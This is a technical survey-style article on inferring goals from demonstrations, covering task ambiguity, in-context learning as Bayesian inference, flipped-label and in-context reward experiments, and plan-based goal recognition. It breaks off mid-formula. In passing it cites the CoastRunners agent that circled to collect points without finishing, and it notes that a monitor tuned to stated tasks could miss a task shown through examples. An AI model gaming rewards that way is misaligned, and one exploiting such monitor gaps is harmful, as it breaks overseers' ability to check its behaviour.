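# Inferring Goals from Demonstrations in Context, and the Ambiguity That Remains

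## What it means to show a task instead of stating it

A person can give an AI model a task by stating it or by showing it. Stating it means writing an instruction, or a program that scores the result. Showing it means putting examples of the wanted behaviour in the model's input and letting the model continue with new material. Many tasks are easier to show than to put into words, and showing has been common since 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 picked up tasks from a few examples without further training. But a handful of examples nearly always fits several tasks at once, a problem much older than language models.

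Suppose a table holds a red cup, a blue cup, a red book and a green book. A person moves the red cup from the table to a shelf three times, and somebody puts it back each time. A robot with a recording of this in its input then has to do the same job, but at least three goals fit the recording.

| Goal | Red cup on the table | Red cup gone |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cup | The red cup will do | Move the blue cup |
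| Move a red thing | The red cup will do | Move the red book |
| Move a red cup | The red cup will do | Move nothing |

While the red cup is on the table, a robot that reaches for it acts correctly under all three goals. The goals require different actions only when the red cup is absent. These three are the candidate goals, the ones an observer considers possible explanations of what it sees. The intended goal is the candidate that the person wants pursued in new situations. Task ambiguity means that more than one candidate is consistent with everything shown, though the candidates need not be equally probable. A person content with any cup would probably have taken the blue one at some point, so three red cups in a row lower the probability of "move a cup", by an amount that Bayes' rule gives, without ruling it out.

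The person might also want this particular cup on the shelf, so that no other red cup would do. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe the same ambiguity in a mouse that runs towards cheese, which may be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. More generally, they ask how to tell a goal described by the propositions p₁, …, pₙ from one described by the same propositions plus one more, as with "move a cup" and "move a red cup". They conclude that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal. That goes further than the cup case requires, since an observer with a short list of candidate goals can rearrange the table and see which one still fits the person's behavior. But this test can only distinguish between goals the observer has thought to list.

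### Demonstrations, end states and learning in context

A demonstration is a recorded instance of the wanted behaviour, either an input with its output or a sequence of states and actions. Each of the three trips to the shelf is a demonstration. An end state is the world after someone has acted, shown without the actions. A visitor who enters the room late sees a red cup on the shelf and three other objects on the table, but cannot tell whether the person carried the cup there or left it in place while clearing everything else off the shelf.

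Most of the systems that receive this material are sequence models, which are trained to predict the next element of a sequence, such as a word or a robot action, from what came before. In-context learning is a change in such a model's behaviour caused by material in its input, with its weights (the numbers fixed in training) unchanged. A standard example is a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci" and then ends with "goodbye". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much broader use of the term in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. On their account, a sequence task calls for in-context learning whenever the best policy with access to all earlier observations outperforms the best policy that sees only the current observation and the time step. Under this definition, context includes instructions, role descriptions and the sentence that settles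 what a pronoun refers to, as well as examples.

In-context imitation is the case where the material is a demonstration of behaviour and the output is actions. A survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Learning for Robots*, writes it as

A_t ~ π_θ(· | h_t, C_t),

where A_t is the next block of actions, h_t is the history of observations and actions in the current attempt, C_t is the context (here the demonstration) and θ stands for the weights. The weights stay the same throughout, so deleting C_t takes away everything the demonstration contributed. Some systems also work from a single demonstration but use it to adjust the weights. "One-shot" describes both kinds, because the phrase counts the examples and leaves open where the system stores what it got from them.

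### Goal, intention, reward function, instruction

In everyday speech, "goal" can mean either the state of the world a person wants or whatever in the person's head guides the action. *Understanding and Sharing Intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), a psychological account of how infants come to understand action, uses "goal" only for the mental representation and calls the outside state the desired result. It defines an intention as a goal together with a plan of action chosen to reach it. For example, the person at the table might have the goal that a red cup be on the shelf and the intention to carry it there by the handle.

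How a task is performed may be part of the goal. In their example, a child who walks up to a closed box with new scissors may want the box open, or she may want to open it by cutting. If someone opens the box before she arrives, she will be pleased in the first case and disappointed in the second. Likewise, someone could put the red cup on the shelf beforehand and see whether the person is satisfied. This distinction determines what a robot should copy. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot can set an object down in the correct place and still violate a requirement to grasp it by the handle, and that two demonstrations with the same goal can differ in order, contact or choice of tool. A goal can also be a means to another goal. The person may want the cup on the shelf so that the table is free for dinner.

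A reward function represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each step of its behaviour. For example, it might give 1 at the step when a red cup arrives on the shelf and 0 at every other step. The three recorded trips earn 1 each under this rule, and they would still earn 1 each if the rule said "cup" or "red thing" instead of "red cup". In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the rewards and the system learns behaviour that earns as much as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

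The formalism does not specify what the reward numbers represent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists instructions, expressed intentions, several kinds of preference, well-being and values as things a reward function could encode. The list comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which distinguishes an AI that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. King Midas, for example, got what he asked for but not what he intended. Gabriel's example for rewards is an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly, collecting points without ever finishing the race.

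The words of an instruction can leave the goal unclear, just as a demonstration can. "Put the cup on the shelf" rules out the books but leaves the colour open, while "Put the red one on the shelf" specifies the colour but not whether to move a cup or a book.

### An ambiguous task and an ambiguous input

Suppose the person has said clearly that only red cups go on the shelf, but the light is too poor for the robot's camera to tell a red cup from a brown one. The robot may pick the wrong object, but the task is clear. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) distinguish this problem from task ambiguity, which arises when the instructions or examples supplied are consistent with more than one task. If the task is to say whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear, but the sentence lacks the information needed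 to do it. The paper's test prompts for task ambiguity use sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which a hidden rule might sort by the animal or by the outdoor location.

Better lighting helps when the room is dim, but it doesn't help a robot that can't tell whether colour matters. That robot needs another example without the red cup, or the person has to tell it.

Whether an instruction is ambiguous can depend on the scene as well as the wording. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen instructions for robots, counts an instruction as ambiguous if at least one step in making a plan allows several choices, given the state of the environment. By this definition, "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous with several cups in view and unambiguous with one. The scene matters similarly for a demonstration. The three recorded trips are consistent with more than one goal from the start, but this has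 no practical effect until somebody takes the red cup away.

### What "the model inferred the goal" can mean

A sequence model outputs a probability for each possible next element. It can do this well without having a goal of its own, so it is unclear what researchers mean when they report that a model inferred a goal. The standard answer, from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), is that a model predicting text can represent the beliefs and aims of the text's likely author and use that representation to predict what comes next.

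In a toy experiment, Andreas generated 10,000 short documents from three types of author. Some believed a set of propositions A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both. Andreas then trained a small neural network to predict the documents without giving it author labels. Yet a linear classifier reading the network's internal activity at the fifth proposition identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type documents, 89% of its output was A-type propositions. The network as a whole held none of these sets of beliefs, since its samples contradicted one another. By analogy, a model conditioned on the cup recording can represent a person who wants red cups on shelves, and predict that person's next movement, without itself wanting anything about cups.

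The claim "the model inferred that the goal is to move red cups" can rest on three kinds of evidence. The first is what the model does when the candidate goals call for different actions. For example, with the red cup gone, the arm might go to the blue cup, to the red book, or nowhere. The second is the goal the model states when asked. The third is what its internal activity encodes, which can be tested by reading the activity with a classifier (a probe) or by changing the activity and observing the output.

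Behaviour is the most direct evidence, because it is what affects the person at the table, but it can mislead. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of the goal. A robot whose gripper cannot hold a book will stand still when the red cup disappears, just like a robot that has inferred the goal "move a red cup". Success can also be consistent with more than one rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, observe that a model which perfectly sorts sentences by whether they contain "lizard" might be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test includes.

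A model's stated goal can fail to match its behaviour even when the examples leave no doubt about the rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four language models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to single out one rule within the class of rules under study. Each example had seven or eight attributes, of which the rule used at most four. On new cases, split evenly between the two labels, the models' direct predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time. The rules that the same models wrote down were right on 50% to 63% of those cases, where chance is 50%. No model ever listed exactly the relevant attributes; on average they listed 6.6 to 7.5, nearly all of those given.

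A system can sort correctly but describe its sorting badly because continuing a pattern and describing it are different outputs, and training for one need not produce the other. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to state rules. It then recovered the whole rule 96% of the time, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to chance. Training on both tasks together brought accuracy on each to at least 97%.

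The gap also appears when the output is a course of action. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) puts models into a text adventure. Recorded episodes show which weapon or preparation defeats which kind of guardian, but they don't state the rule. The quality of the rule that models stated correlated with efficient success at 0.54 across 48 pairings of model and task, compared with 0.85 among seven human participants. Some models did fairly well even though what they wrote showed almost no grasp of the rule. In one task, their success followed the chance that the right item appeared in the demonstrations, which suggests that they were copying items they had seen.

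These gaps probably shrink as models improve. In tests that Sherburn and colleagues mostly finished by mid-2023, GPT-3 explained simple sorting rules correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. The 2026 experiments used small and medium-sized models, much weaker than the best available by the end of that year, so their percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. The experiments do establish that a model can act correctly without correctly explaining its action.

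For a chatbot, doing a task is not very different from stating it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a purely conversational model has no strong distinction between action and communication, so when two of its statements conflict, there is no separate action to settle the conflict. The difference is clear for a robot arm, but for a language model it depends on whether the prompt asks for the next answer or for the rule.

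Researchers have found traces of the demonstrated task in models' internal activity. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examined how a small Google model, Gemma-2 2B, turns present-tense verbs into the past. A verb like "put" is the same in both tenses, so an example that uses it fits copying equally well. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the model still answered 95% of cases correctly. When the researchers overwrote its activity at the unambiguous examples with activity from wholly ambiguous prompts, accuracy dropped to almost zero. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because a probe can read out information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions.

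The trace may also depend on how the model received the task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave the same models a task either through examples or through a written instruction. For each method, they identified the 20 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the right answer. The two sets shared only seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. A monitor tuned to stated tasks could therefore miss the same task when it is shown through examples.

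None of these kinds of evidence can distinguish the candidate goals if it comes from the original table. The arm goes to the red cup under every candidate. The sentence "move the red cup to the shelf" accurately describes all three trips but leaves open whether the goal also covers blue cups or red books. Training a probe requires labelling stretches of activity "cup", "red thing" or "red cup", and in these recordings all three labels apply to the same moments. Even a machine that merely replayed the recorded arm movement, with no representation of cups or colours, would put the red cup on the shelf as long as the cup was in its original position.

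## How a sequence model turns examples into a guess about the task

Engineers train a sequence model only to predict what comes next, so it is not obvious why three recorded trips to a shelf should lead it to infer anything about red cups. The usual explanation, which is close to Andreas's account of authors, is that a model predicts better if it infers what kind of source produced its input, and the examples in a prompt are evidence about that source. Under this explanation, in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference, which leads to testable predictions.

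### Hidden concepts in the training text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) formalizes the idea mathematically. In its model of training text, each document starts with a randomly chosen concept, which governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow the name, and then an occupation. The concept isn't stated in the text, but a sequence model that infers it from the first few sentences will predict the rest more accurately.

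A prompt can use this ability. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". The lines don't form a normal biography, because they jump from one person to the next, but each fits the pattern of name and nationality.

Write g for a possible task, D for the demonstrations, x for a new input and y for the output. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task after the demonstrations:

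p(g | D) = p(D | g) p(g) / Σ_h p(D | h) p(h)

The prior p(g) is the probability of the task before the demonstrations, which for a language model depends on how common that kind of text was in training. The likelihood p(D | g) is the probability of seeing these demonstrations if g is the task. The sum runs over all the tasks h under consideration, so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by the posterior (strictly, x also counts as evidence about the task):

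p(y | x, D) = Σ_g p(y | x, g) p(g | D)

The inference is implicit. The model's output probabilities match the ones the formula gives, but the model need not carry out these steps or store a list of tasks.

Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor eventually does as well as any predictor could, provided that the examples distinguish the right concept from the others. As examples accumulate, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially. The condition for this is

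Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

for every wrong concept θ, where θ* is the right one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the left side adds it up over the words or symbols of a single example. The right side is the noise that comes from joining unrelated examples together, as when "Mahatma Gandhi" follows "German". Longer examples help because they add terms to the left side.

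The proof assumes that the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate a sequence by stepping between unseen states that each emit a symbol. It also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of that text exactly, that the prompt's concept is in the mixture, and that the separator between examples, such as a line break, is not strong evidence for a wrong concept. Further technical conditions mainly ensure that the prompt never has zero probability under the right concept.

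If two concepts are too similar to satisfy the inequality, the error can still be small. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of an example, because concepts that the examples can't distinguish make nearly the same predictions. But this only helps when the new case resembles the examples, and it no longer does once the red cup is gone.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents, about 10 million symbols and five concepts. They trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older kind of network) to predict it. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose when the examples were more numerous or longer. With a vocabulary of 50 symbols and 64 examples of ten symbols each, a 4-layer transformer was right 60% of the time, a 16-layer transformer 85% and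 an LSTM 96%.

The networks' ability to learn from examples in the prompt depended on their training data. Extra examples did not help when all the training documents shared one concept, or when the training data contained every possible transition between symbols in random order. The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data.

Large language models are less limited than this last result suggests. A post by the Stanford AI Lab, which draws on the work of Xie and colleagues, describes a test in which GPT-3 learned to sort sports under "animal" and vegetables under "sport" almost perfectly, though this task is unlikely to appear in any training text. The post suggests that a model can combine concepts it has learned separately, such as a way of sorting words and an operation that swaps labels. That would widen the set of tasks a model can infer but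 also make the set harder to list.

*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) objects that nobody has verified the assumption that trained models fit their training distribution almost perfectly. It also disputes an earlier result which implies that demonstrations always reduce ambiguity, and traces the error to its neglect of unequal priors. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the theorem covers an idealised predictor and doesn't establish that arbitrary prompts in natural language trigger Bayesian inference. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that small transformers can come close to the exact posterior in controlled tasks where it is known, which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026) call "Bayesian wind tunnels".

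### The posterior for the three trips

To apply the formula to the red cup, suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for "move a cup", 0.3 for "move a red thing" and 0.2 for "move a red cup", and that the person picks at random among the objects that fit the goal. The table holds two cups, so someone who wants to move any cup to the shelf picks the red one half the time. It also holds two red things, so someone who wants to move any red thing also picks the red cup half the time. Someone who wants to move a red cup picks it every time.

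Three trips with the red cup therefore have a likelihood of 1/8 under each of the first two goals and 1 under the third. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.0625, 0.0375 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3. Dividing each number by 0.3 gives the posterior.

| Goal | Before | After one trip | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cup | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Move a red thing | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
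| Move a red cup | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The goal that started as least probable is now the most probable, because it is the only one under which the blue cup and the red book would never have moved. After ten trips, its probability would be 0.996.

The first trip leaves the observer less certain than before. The three probabilities become more equal, and their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, rises from 1.49 to 1.55 bits. This is a simple example of how, when priors are unequal, a demonstration that counts against the favourite can increase ambiguity before later ones reduce it.

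Now suppose the person did not choose the object. Each time, a colleague held up the red cup and asked whether it belonged on the shelf, and the person put it there. The red cup belongs on the shelf under all three goals, so the likelihood is 1 for each goal, and the posterior equals the prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 however many such trips we observe.

Psychologists call the first assumption strong sampling and the second weak sampling. Under strong sampling the goal determines which examples appear, so it is informative that the blue cup never moved. Under weak sampling something else determines which examples appear, and the goal only determines what happens to them. (A third kind of demonstrator picks examples in order to teach, which makes each one more informative still.)

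The same recording can therefore support different actions. With the red cup gone, an observer who assumes strong sampling will probably conclude that nothing should move, while one who assumes weak sampling will favour moving the blue cup. The recording may not show which assumption is right, because the colleague might be standing out of view.

The theory of Xie and colleagues assumes strong sampling. They generate each example, including its input, from the concept, so the choice of inputs is itself evidence about the task. A language model has no separate setting for this assumption. Its training text presumably includes both lists of examples chosen to fit a rule and lists of whatever examples were available, so the model has to infer from the prompt which kind it contains.

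The likelihoods here are easy to compute because only the object varies. If the recording also showed the path of the person's arm, the observer would need to know how probable that path is under each goal, and computing that usually requires a planner.

### Averaging over goals or committing to one

A posterior still has to become an action. With the red cup gone, a model that averages over the goals gives a probability of 0.21 to moving the blue cup, 0.13 to moving the red book and 0.67 to moving nothing. A robot that samples its action from these numbers will move something one time in three. A model that commits finds the most probable goal g* and predicts as if it were certain:

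p(y | x, D) = p(y | x, g*), where g* = argmax_g p(g | D)

This robot always stays still, whether the leading goal has a probability of 0.67 or 0.99, so its behaviour doesn't show how much doubt is left. A designer could use the averaging model's probabilities, which do show the doubt, to make the robot stop and ask.

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, looked for evidence of which of these a language model does. They gave GPT-3.5 a sequence of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process had produced it. With few flips, the model answered with high confidence that the sequence was random. Past some length, which differed between patterns, its answers quickly changed to high confidence that the sequence was not random. GPT-3.5 showed similar switches when it had to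 continue a sequence, first producing flips that looked random and then, with enough context, repeating the pattern.

Bigelow and colleagues take these sharp transitions as a sign that the model commits to one hypothesis, reasoning that averaging over hypotheses would produce gradual change. But averaging can also produce a fast switch, which weakens the inference. A flip that fits a fixed pattern has probability 1 under that pattern and 1/2 under a fair coin, so each such flip doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. Once the pattern's probability reaches 11%, six more matching flips raise it to 89%. Only a complete switch after a single flip would clearly indicate commitment.

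A later paper by some of the same researchers treats sudden changes as the result of gradually accumulating evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), the model of behaviour is an equation for the log odds of a concept c against its opposite c′:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of the evidence from each. The exponent makes later examples count for less when α is between 0 and 1. The last term represents activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activity with strength m. Steering shifts the prior and examples add evidence, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. As the log odds rise steadily, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest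 at 50%.

In the cup scene with strong sampling, the odds for "move a red cup" against the other two goals together start at 1 to 4 and double with each trip, so they are even after two trips. This assumes α = 0 in the equation. If α were 0.5, the odds would become even after four trips.

The researchers tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five personas that the model does not normally adopt, such as a psychopathic one. The prompt contained up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as the persona would. After fitting the four constants, the researchers predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.98. They also predicted how many examples the model needed to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. Near that number, a few more examples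 can change the model's answers substantially.

An S-shaped curve with free constants would fit many kinds of gradual-then-sudden change. The finding that the effects of examples and steering add up in log odds is better evidence for the Bayesian reading, because the equation could have failed there. But the researchers fitted averages over many questions, which could rise smoothly even if the model jumped on each one. They also considered only a concept and its opposite, while the cup scene already has three candidates.

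### Prediction while many tasks still fit

Bayesian prediction is hardest to compute when the examples have ruled out few candidates, because many then contribute to the average. To measure how well transformers predict in such cases, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, built an artificial benchmark called MetaHMM. It contains about 12,000 hidden Markov models assembled from shared parts. That is few enough for a program to compute the exact Bayesian prediction at every position in a sequence, so a transformer's predictions can be compared with the exact ones, which isn't possible with natural text.

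The researchers trained transformers of four sizes on sequences of 200 symbols. The transformers matched the exact answer at the start of a sequence, diverged from it within a few symbols, and then slowly approached it again as the context grew and fewer candidates remained. Larger models had a smaller gap, but the gap rose and then fell at every size. Training on more short sequences did not remove this early rise.

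The researchers' explanation is that a model can memorise how often symbols occur, which is enough for the first few positions. After that, there are too many possible sequences to memorise and still too many candidates to weigh. A transformer uses about the same amount of computation on these harder positions as on the easier ones that follow.

As a remedy, Gagnon and colleagues trained a second network to guess the task from the context so far. They drew several guesses, predicted the next symbol under each and averaged the predictions. With five guesses, a model with 1.1 million parameters came about as close to the exact answer as an ordinary model with 6.3 million, and more guesses brought it closer. But the method made the largest model slightly worse.

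These networks are thousands of times smaller than commercial language models, and models that reason at length before answering can use more computation on an ambiguous case. We therefore don't know how large any such gap is in either type of model, but a prompt with three demonstrations is the kind of input where it would arise.

Better computation cannot make up for evidence missing from the examples. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives a limit on accuracy that comes from uncertainty about the task. For example, a robot that computes the exact posterior for the red cup still has a one-in-three chance of being wrong if it stays still.

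### Random and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels in the examples often hardly mislead a model, although they should if it infers the task from them. They gave six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then replaced each label with one picked at random from the possible labels. Across 26 datasets, performance usually fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

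Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Examples that did not pair inputs with labels were about as useful as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that a model may ignore the mapping in the demonstrations and use one it already has from training. The examples mainly indicate the kind of input and the possible labels.

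The Stanford AI Lab post defends the Bayesian account by pointing out that random labels remove only one source of evidence about the task. The inputs, the set of labels and the format still provide evidence. For example, a prompt full of film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" clearly suggests sentiment analysis, even if half the labels are wrong.

A calculation supports this defence. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and assigns each label an 80% chance of being right. If 8 of 16 labels are right and 8 are wrong, the evidence cancels and the odds stay at 99 to 1. So a Bayesian model would perform just as well with random labels, but so would a model that ignored the labels. Flipped labels distinguish the two models, because each one multiplies the Bayesian model's odds of the reversed meaning by four. After four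 flipped labels, the reversed meaning has a probability of 72%.

Experiments with flipped labels show that models do use the mapping, but to very different degrees. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) scored models against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below chance. Large models scored below chance, while small ones stayed closer to the labels' usual meanings. GPT-3 fell only to chance.

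Further training to follow written requests, called instruction tuning, weakened models' ability to follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels can restore this ability. The tuned models followed flipped labels well above chance on some datasets, although their training had included no flipped labels. In Bayesian terms, symbol tuning appears to have weakened the prior that labels have their usual meanings.

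The evidence on small models is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot learn a reversed mapping, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so with two labels it is always zero. The more useful result is that answers matched the flipped labels 52% of the time on one film-review dataset and 53% on another, about what guessing would give. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels to some extent, including non-transformers with just over a billion parameters.

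How much the mapping matters also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Examples in the prompt worked very badly on their own, but adjusting the model's weights as well helped considerably. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), models that take audio as input behaved much like those of Min and colleagues. They still answered in the right format when the labels were shuffled, and the paper concludes that they mostly take the format and the set of labels from the examples.

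### Rewards that hardly matter

A more recent challenge comes from agents that learn from their own attempts. The prompt contains the model's earlier attempts at a task, each with its score, and the model tries again. If it treats the scores as evidence, it should imitate the good attempts and avoid the bad ones. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science.

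In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, made up to 50 attempts at each task. It did clearly better than a model with no memory of earlier attempts. But it did almost as well when the researchers reversed the scores so that the worst attempts looked best. Results with random scores or no scores were statistically indistinguishable from those with true scores.

Six models then received fixed sets of attempts in which only the scores changed. In 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem (3.9%), models did better with true scores than with random scores, reversed scores or no memory. In 133 combinations, memory helped but true scores did not beat both random and reversed ones. In the other 213, memory didn't help. The criterion is strict because a tie counts as no effect of the scores.

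Copying helps explain the pattern. Without any memory, 16% of Qwen's programs matched one of ten earlier attempts, and 34% did when the prompt included those attempts without scores. Adding scores moved the model towards good attempts and away from bad ones, but the largest such effect was only about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt at all. Even with its low score attached, the worst attempt reappeared in 2.5% of outputs, compared with 0.7% when the model hadn't seen it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of outputs that repeated it from 3% to 13%. Telling the model not to repeat earlier attempts had almost no effect.

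Kwon and colleagues also shuffled the lines of the attempts in the prompt. On one set of programming problems, the average score was 0.245 with intact attempts, 0.243 with shuffled ones, and 0.122 with attempts at a different problem. The researchers read this as evidence that the model relies on the attempts' surface form and relevance to the task, not on whether they make sense. The ScienceWorld result is less informative because the score was −42.2 with intact attempts and −43.0 with attempts at other tasks, which left little advantage for shuffling to remove.

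These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model in this setting learns by reinforcement. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it infers a task from examples, because the prompt here already states the task. The scores are evidence about which solution works, so a model could be certain of the goal and still use the scores poorly.

The copying may even be a reasonable prediction of how the text continues. In ordinary text, a list of similar attempts probably continues with another similar attempt, whether or not the earlier ones succeeded. A model that infers it is continuing such a list is right about the document, even though the user wanted a better program than the ones listed.

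The wording of the scores also matters. When the researchers replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words ranging from "failure" to "success", reversing the scores did hurt performance. The open models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were mid-range, so the largest models may use scores better.

### The part of the account that survives

The experiments support the general form of the Bayesian account, in which a model's output combines a prior with evidence from the prompt. That evidence includes the inputs, the format, the set of labels, and how the inputs are paired with the labels. A strong prior takes more contrary examples to overturn, and a change in training can weaken it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that a family of Bayesian predictors also captures the different strategies of models trained on mixtures of tasks.

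Models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) confirms that models use the labels and can learn new tasks from them. But labels near the end of the prompt have more influence, and preferences from training persisted however many examples the prompt contained. Bayes' rule would give three identical trips to the shelf equal weight in any order. Yet even in GINC, where the theory should fit best, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

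Work on models' internal mechanisms suggests why they only approximate Bayes' rule. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences when the labels are arbitrary. Components in the later layers compare the new sentence with the classes of the earlier ones and copy the matching label, which is closer to looking something up than to weighing hypotheses. When the labels are meaningful words, the same types of component carry the influence of the examples, while the influence of the words' meanings comes from elsewhere in the network. These two influences resemble a likelihood and a prior, but such a mechanism need not weight them as Bayes' rule does.

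The guarantee that more examples lead to the right task also holds only if the model can represent that task and the examples distinguish it from the other tasks the model can represent. Recordings made by someone who was handed the red cup every time fail the second condition, however long they are. To predict what a model given these recordings will do when the red cup is gone, an engineer would have to know whether it favoured cups or colours before seeing them.

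## Recognising a goal from the actions seen so far

The posterior for the three trips to the shelf was based only on which object the person moved each time. A recording also shows the route, which can reveal the goal before the person reaches it. Someone who walks past the blue cup to fetch the red one probably did not want just any cup. To calculate this probability, an observer has to work out how far the person went out of their way under each possible goal. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name goal recognition. Their methods also help distinguish a recording that fits several goals from a clear recording that the observer has misread.

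### The formal problem

A goal recognition problem consists of a domain, an initial state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The domain lists the possible actions, with the facts each one requires, the facts it changes and its cost. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, such as "the red cup is on the shelf". A plan for a goal is a sequence of actions that achieves it from the initial state. A plan fits the observations if it contains all the observed actions in the same order. It may contain other actions in between, since some actions may have gone unobserved. The solution is a probability for each candidate goal, or the set of candidates that fit best. In plan recognition, the solution also includes the plan.

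Older systems compared the observations with a library of plans. Huber, Durfee and Wellman, in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (1994), converted the written procedures of a military reconnaissance team into a network of probabilities. A team member that saw another moving towards some trees could then predict that it was about to take cover there. Huber and his colleagues noted that a single action usually serves several goals, while a sequence tends to narrow them down. This approach requires someone to write a library containing every plan the agent might use.

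Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that takes a goal and finds a plan for it. They ran the planner for each candidate goal and checked which goal would make the observed actions sensible. This is called inverse planning.

### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner's first method, from 2009, kept a candidate goal only if one of its optimal plans fitted the observations, so a single wasted step can eliminate every candidate, including the true one. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gives the example of an agent that crosses an 11-by-11 grid to one of six goals without taking a shortest path. The 2009 method rejects all six goals, while the 2010 method ranks them. It favours three wrong goals at the start and two wrong ones after step 7, and settles on the true goal after step 11.

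The newer method computes two costs for each candidate G. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that fits the observations. The other is c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not fit them. The difference is

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

If Δ is large, an agent pursuing G would have had to go out of its way to act as observed. To turn costs into probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of behaviour falls exponentially with its cost. P(O | G) is proportional to exp(−β c(G, O)), and P(¬O | G) to exp(−β c(G, ¬O)). Since the two add up to 1,

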